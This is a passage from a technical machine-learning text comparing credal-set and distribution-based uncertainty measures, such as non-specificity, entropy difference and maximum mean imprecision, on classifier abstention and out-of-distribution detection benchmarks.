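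| Mutual information | 0.9807 | 0.766 | 0.864 | 0.825 | 0.907 |
| Summed variance | 0.9815 | 0.769 | 0.847 | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.9823 | 0.817 | 0.873 | 0.851 | 0.913 |
| Non-specificity | 0.9822 | 0.830 | 0.880 | 0.856 | 0.917 |
| Entropy difference | 0.9764 | 0.780 | 0.874 | 0.793 | 0.931 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | 0.9819 | 0.804 | 0.863 | 0.846 | 0.909 |

In abstention tests, most differences in the area under the accuracy-rejection curve are in the third or fourth decimal place, partly because the range of useful scores is narrow. A model with 90% accuracy scores 0.9 if it refuses inputs at random, and at most 0.995 if it refuses all its mistakes first. A model also tends to refuse many of the same inputs whichever uncertainty measure it uses.

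The measures differ more clearly on detection. Non-specificity had the highest average on seven of the eight detection benchmarks, and on CIFAR-10 against SVHN it was significantly better than all five other measures in every model family. This favours the credal set, but the choice of measure had a larger effect than the choice of representation. Averaged over the eight benchmarks, non-specificity scored 0.006 higher than the Wasserstein distance, the best measure for distributions. On the same credal sets, it scored 0.023 higher than entropy difference, and on the same distributions, the Wasserstein distance scored 0.015 higher than mutual information.

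The advantage of credal sets also depends on which uncertainty measures are compared. The Wasserstein distance and maximum mean imprecision both use total variation, but the Wasserstein distance averages over the members, while maximum mean imprecision takes an extreme over the set. The Wasserstein distance did better on all eight detection benchmarks, so a test of only these two measures would have favored distributions over credal sets.

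In some settings, the choice of network mattered most. When the unfamiliar inputs were ships from other datasets, packed ensembles scored at least 0.922 with every measure, while the Bayesian network with a Gaussian posterior never scored above 0.752. Someone using that Bayesian network would gain far more from changing the model than from changing the representation.

### Why entropy difference falls behind

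Entropy difference came last on all six abstention benchmarks. Its main weakness is that entropy changes quickly near certainty and very little around an even split. With two classes, suppose one set gives the first class a probability from 0.05 to 0.15 and another gives it 0.45 to 0.55. Both intervals are 0.1 wide, so both sets have a maximum mean imprecision of 0.1 and a non-specificity of 0.1 bits, but their entropy differences are 0.32 and 0.007 bits. Entropy difference is therefore much larger when confident members disagree slightly than when undecided members disagree by the same amount. Classifiers tend to make more mistakes where they are undecided, which probably explains the poor abstention scores.

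The measure also stops increasing once a set contains both the centre of the triangle and a corner. With two classes, the intervals from 0.5 to 1 and from 0 to 1 both have an entropy difference of one bit, although only the second expresses total ignorance.

Chau and colleagues state that entropy difference violates monotonicity, the requirement that a more cautious lower probability never counts as less uncertain. The violation cannot occur if one computes the entropies over the core, because a more cautious lower probability has a larger core, and enlarging a set cannot lower its maximum entropy or raise its minimum.

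Non-specificity depends on the bounds for every event, so it detects differences that the other two set measures miss. In the earlier example with four animals, replacing the members' hull with the much larger interval set raises non-specificity from 0.83 to 1.17 bits, while entropy difference stays at one bit and maximum mean imprecision at 1.

### The credal wrapper against its baselines

The earlier evidence for credal sets comes mainly from the 2025 credal wrapper. Wang and colleagues compared the wrapper's entropy difference with the mutual information of the same members over 15 runs. The wrapper scored higher on every detection benchmark, though the gain varied widely. For an ensemble of five ResNet-50 networks, the score for detecting SVHN images rose from 0.896 to 0.938 with CIFAR-10 training and from 0.738 to 0.802 with CIFAR-100 training. For a Bayesian ResNet-18, the gain on SVHN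 was less than 0.001.

The comparison also included ensemble distribution distillation, which trains one network to output a Dirichlet distribution that imitates the ensemble. With the VGG16 architecture, it scored 0.912 on SVHN, between the ensemble's mutual information (0.897) and the wrapper (0.920).

But mutual information is a weak baseline. The appendix also reports total uncertainty. For an ordinary ensemble, this is the entropy of the members' average prediction, and for the wrapper it is the highest entropy in the credal set. The table shows both kinds of score for the ResNet-50 ensembles. Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs of other objects, and ImageNet-O contains images that classifiers tend to mistake for familiar ones.

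| Score | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-100 against SVHN | ImageNet against ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.896 | 0.869 | 0.738 | 0.657 |
| Wrapper, entropy difference | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.802 | 0.662 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.948 | 0.888 | 0.785 | 0.502 |
| Wrapper, highest entropy | 0.954 | 0.893 | 0.807 | 0.549 |

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the entropy of the ordinary average, which needs no credal set, beats the wrapper's epistemic uncertainty. The wrapper still improves total uncertainty, but only by 0.006, compared with its gain of 0.042 over mutual information. On ImageNet-O, however, the average's entropy does no better than guessing, and only the two epistemic measures help much.

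This also weakens the argument that the wrapper saves computation. Wang and colleagues report that five wrapped networks detect SVHN better (0.935) than 25 ordinary ones (0.913), and that 25 networks take about 4.5 seconds per image on a processor, compared with 0.9 for five. But the 0.913 is again for mutual information, and three ordinary networks in the same experiment reach 0.943 with the entropy of their average prediction.

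The calibration results are mixed. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. For the VGG16 ensemble, the wrapper's single prediction, the intersection probability, reduced this error from 0.314 to 0.200 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but raised it from 0.015 to 0.033 on ordinary test images. The error fell for both Bayesian networks on both kinds of image, although on corrupted images it fell by less than it did for the ensemble.

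A likely cause of the ensemble's results is that the intersection probability gives a dissenting member more influence than averaging does. If four networks give one of two classes a probability of 0.99 and a fifth gives it 0.5, the average is 0.892 and the intersection probability is 0.745. Lower confidence helps when a model is badly overconfident, and the VGG16 ensemble classified only about 25% of the corrupted images correctly. It makes the estimates worse when the ensemble's confidence is already about right. The distilled network had an even lower error on the corrupted images, 0.122, so the credal set isn't the only way to reduce overconfidence.

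The wrapper experiments also differ from the 2026 comparison in which measure performed best. With VGG16, entropy difference beat non-specificity in all six tests, for example by 0.920 to 0.904 for the ensemble on SVHN. In the 2026 study, non-specificity won for ordinary ensembles on the same pair of datasets, by 0.845 to 0.795. The two experiments used different architectures and training schedules. Non-specificity is the better supported choice because it won across six model families, but it does not always perform best.

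### Measures that work with many classes

Non-specificity is impractical with many classes because it needs a mass for every set of them. None of the datasets in the 2026 comparison has more than ten. Chau and colleagues proposed maximum mean imprecision partly as a more practical alternative. If L is the lower probability and U the upper, it is

MMI = max over events A of [U(A) − L(A)].

This also appears to require every event, so they provide an upper bound that needs only the single classes:

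MMI ≤ 1 − sum of L over the single classes.

The bound follows from coherence, because U(A) − L(A) equals 1 − L(not A) − L(A), and L(A) and L(not A) are each at least the sum of the lower probabilities of their classes.

The bound is always exact for an ensemble of two members, but it can be loose for larger ensembles. Suppose three networks predict (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). Every class has lower probability 0, so the bound is 1, but no event's probability varies by more than 0.5 across the networks.

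Chau and colleagues tested maximum mean imprecision and its bound on abstention, using ten predictors with different training settings and problems with 7, 10 and 100 classes. Maximum mean imprecision performed almost identically to non-specificity, and both beat entropy difference. With 100 classes, their method could not feasibly compute the exact measures, but the bound still beat entropy difference.

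González-García and colleagues later found a way to compute the exact value cheaply for an ensemble. They define the epistemic uncertainty of a credal set as half the largest distance between any two of its distributions. With total variation as the distance, this is exactly half the maximum mean imprecision:

Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is half the largest total variation distance (TV) between any two members' predictions, EU = ½ · maxᵢ,ⱼ TV(pᵢ, pⱼ), where TV(p, q) = ½ · Σₖ |p(k) − q(k)| and k ranges over the classes.

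The two agree because U(A) and L(A) are each the probability that some member assigns to A, so searching for the best event first or the best pair of members first gives the same result. Five members form ten pairs, so a problem with 100 classes needs 1,000 subtractions instead of a search over about 10³⁰ events. The bound remains useful for sets that don't come with a short list of members.

Their total uncertainty is the distance from full certainty, which is 1 minus the highest lower probability of any class. The aleatoric uncertainty of a single distribution is 1 minus the probability of its most probable class. This value can differ between members of a set, so a set has a range of aleatoric uncertainty. In the three-member example above, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.15, the total is 0.6 and the aleatoric uncertainty ranges from 0.3 to 0.6. With two classes, the total equals the lowest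 aleatoric uncertainty in the set plus twice the epistemic uncertainty.

González-García and colleagues compared these measures with the older ones on abstention across 64 tabular datasets. Their own aleatoric measure gives a range, so they ranked inputs by its lower end and broke ties with the upper end. The times are for the whole test set.

| Score | Area, up to 10 classes | Area, more than 10 classes | Time, up to 10 classes |
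|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic: non-specificity | 0.871 | not computed | 8.7 s |
| Epistemic: entropy difference | 0.795 | 0.845 | 9.3 s |
| Epistemic: half the largest distance | 0.868 | 0.898 | 0.004 s |
| Total: highest entropy | 0.884 | 0.906 | 9.3 s |
| Total: distance from certainty | 0.886 | 0.910 | 0.001 s |
| Aleatoric: lowest entropy | 0.892 | 0.929 | 0.001 s |
| Aleatoric: lowest distance from certainty | 0.892 | 0.929 | 0.3 s |

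The distance-based epistemic measure performs nearly as well as non-specificity and takes about a two-thousandth of the time to compute. But both aleatoric measures perform better than every epistemic one. Any score that predicts mistakes does well at abstention, and many mistakes come from classes that truly overlap. One of the two best scores, the lowest entropy, doesn't need a credal set, since its value is the same over the convex hull as over the separate members.

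The entropy measures were slow to compute partly because of the solver. For interval sets, the water-pouring method only needs to find the common level. Vu and colleagues calculate that, for ten million classes, this takes about 56 halvings of the search range at an accuracy of 10⁻¹⁰.

The new measures are also sensitive to a single bad ensemble member, as González-García and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose four networks predict (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and a fifth, after a failed training run, predicts (0.05, 0.9, 0.05). The fifth network raises the total uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.95 and the epistemic uncertainty from 0 to 0.425. The Wasserstein distance of the same five members is 0.17. Adding more sound networks would lower this distance further but leave the total and epistemic uncertainty unchanged.

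### What rankings cannot show

Every detection and abstention score above depends only on how the inputs are ranked by uncertainty, not on whether the credal set contains the true distribution over classes. Suppose we move every member's prediction nine tenths of the way towards the ensemble's average. Non-specificity, maximum mean imprecision and the Wasserstein distance all fall to exactly a tenth of their values, so every ranking stays the same. The average prediction and its accuracy also stay the same. The new sets therefore get the same scores as the old ones, even though they are far smaller and may almost never contain the true distribution.

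To stress-test the credal wrapper, Wang and colleagues replaced one of the five ensemble predictions for each image with complete certainty in a single class. The wrapper's detection score for SVHN was 0.949 in this test, compared with 0.938 for the unaltered ensemble. Deliberately making a prediction overconfident didn't lower the score, and may have raised it. They present the result as evidence that the wrapper copes with overconfident members, but measuring coverage would test the sets more directly.

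The 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues also leaves out evidential (Dirichlet) and random-set networks, because they found no principled way to construct a Dirichlet distribution or a random set from the outputs of general predictors. Reading a Dirichlet distribution as a belief function doesn't help, because the experiment would first have to produce the Dirichlet distribution. A Dirichlet distribution over K classes has only K parameters, so it cannot reproduce most arrangements of ensemble members, and any difference in score might come from a poor fit. Random sets raise a similar difficulty, because one would often have to choose among several approximations of the ensemble's lower envelope. The available comparisons that include these networks, such as the 2025 ranking of eight kinds of classifier by Manchingal and colleagues, use separately trained models, so they cannot isolate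 the effect of the representation.
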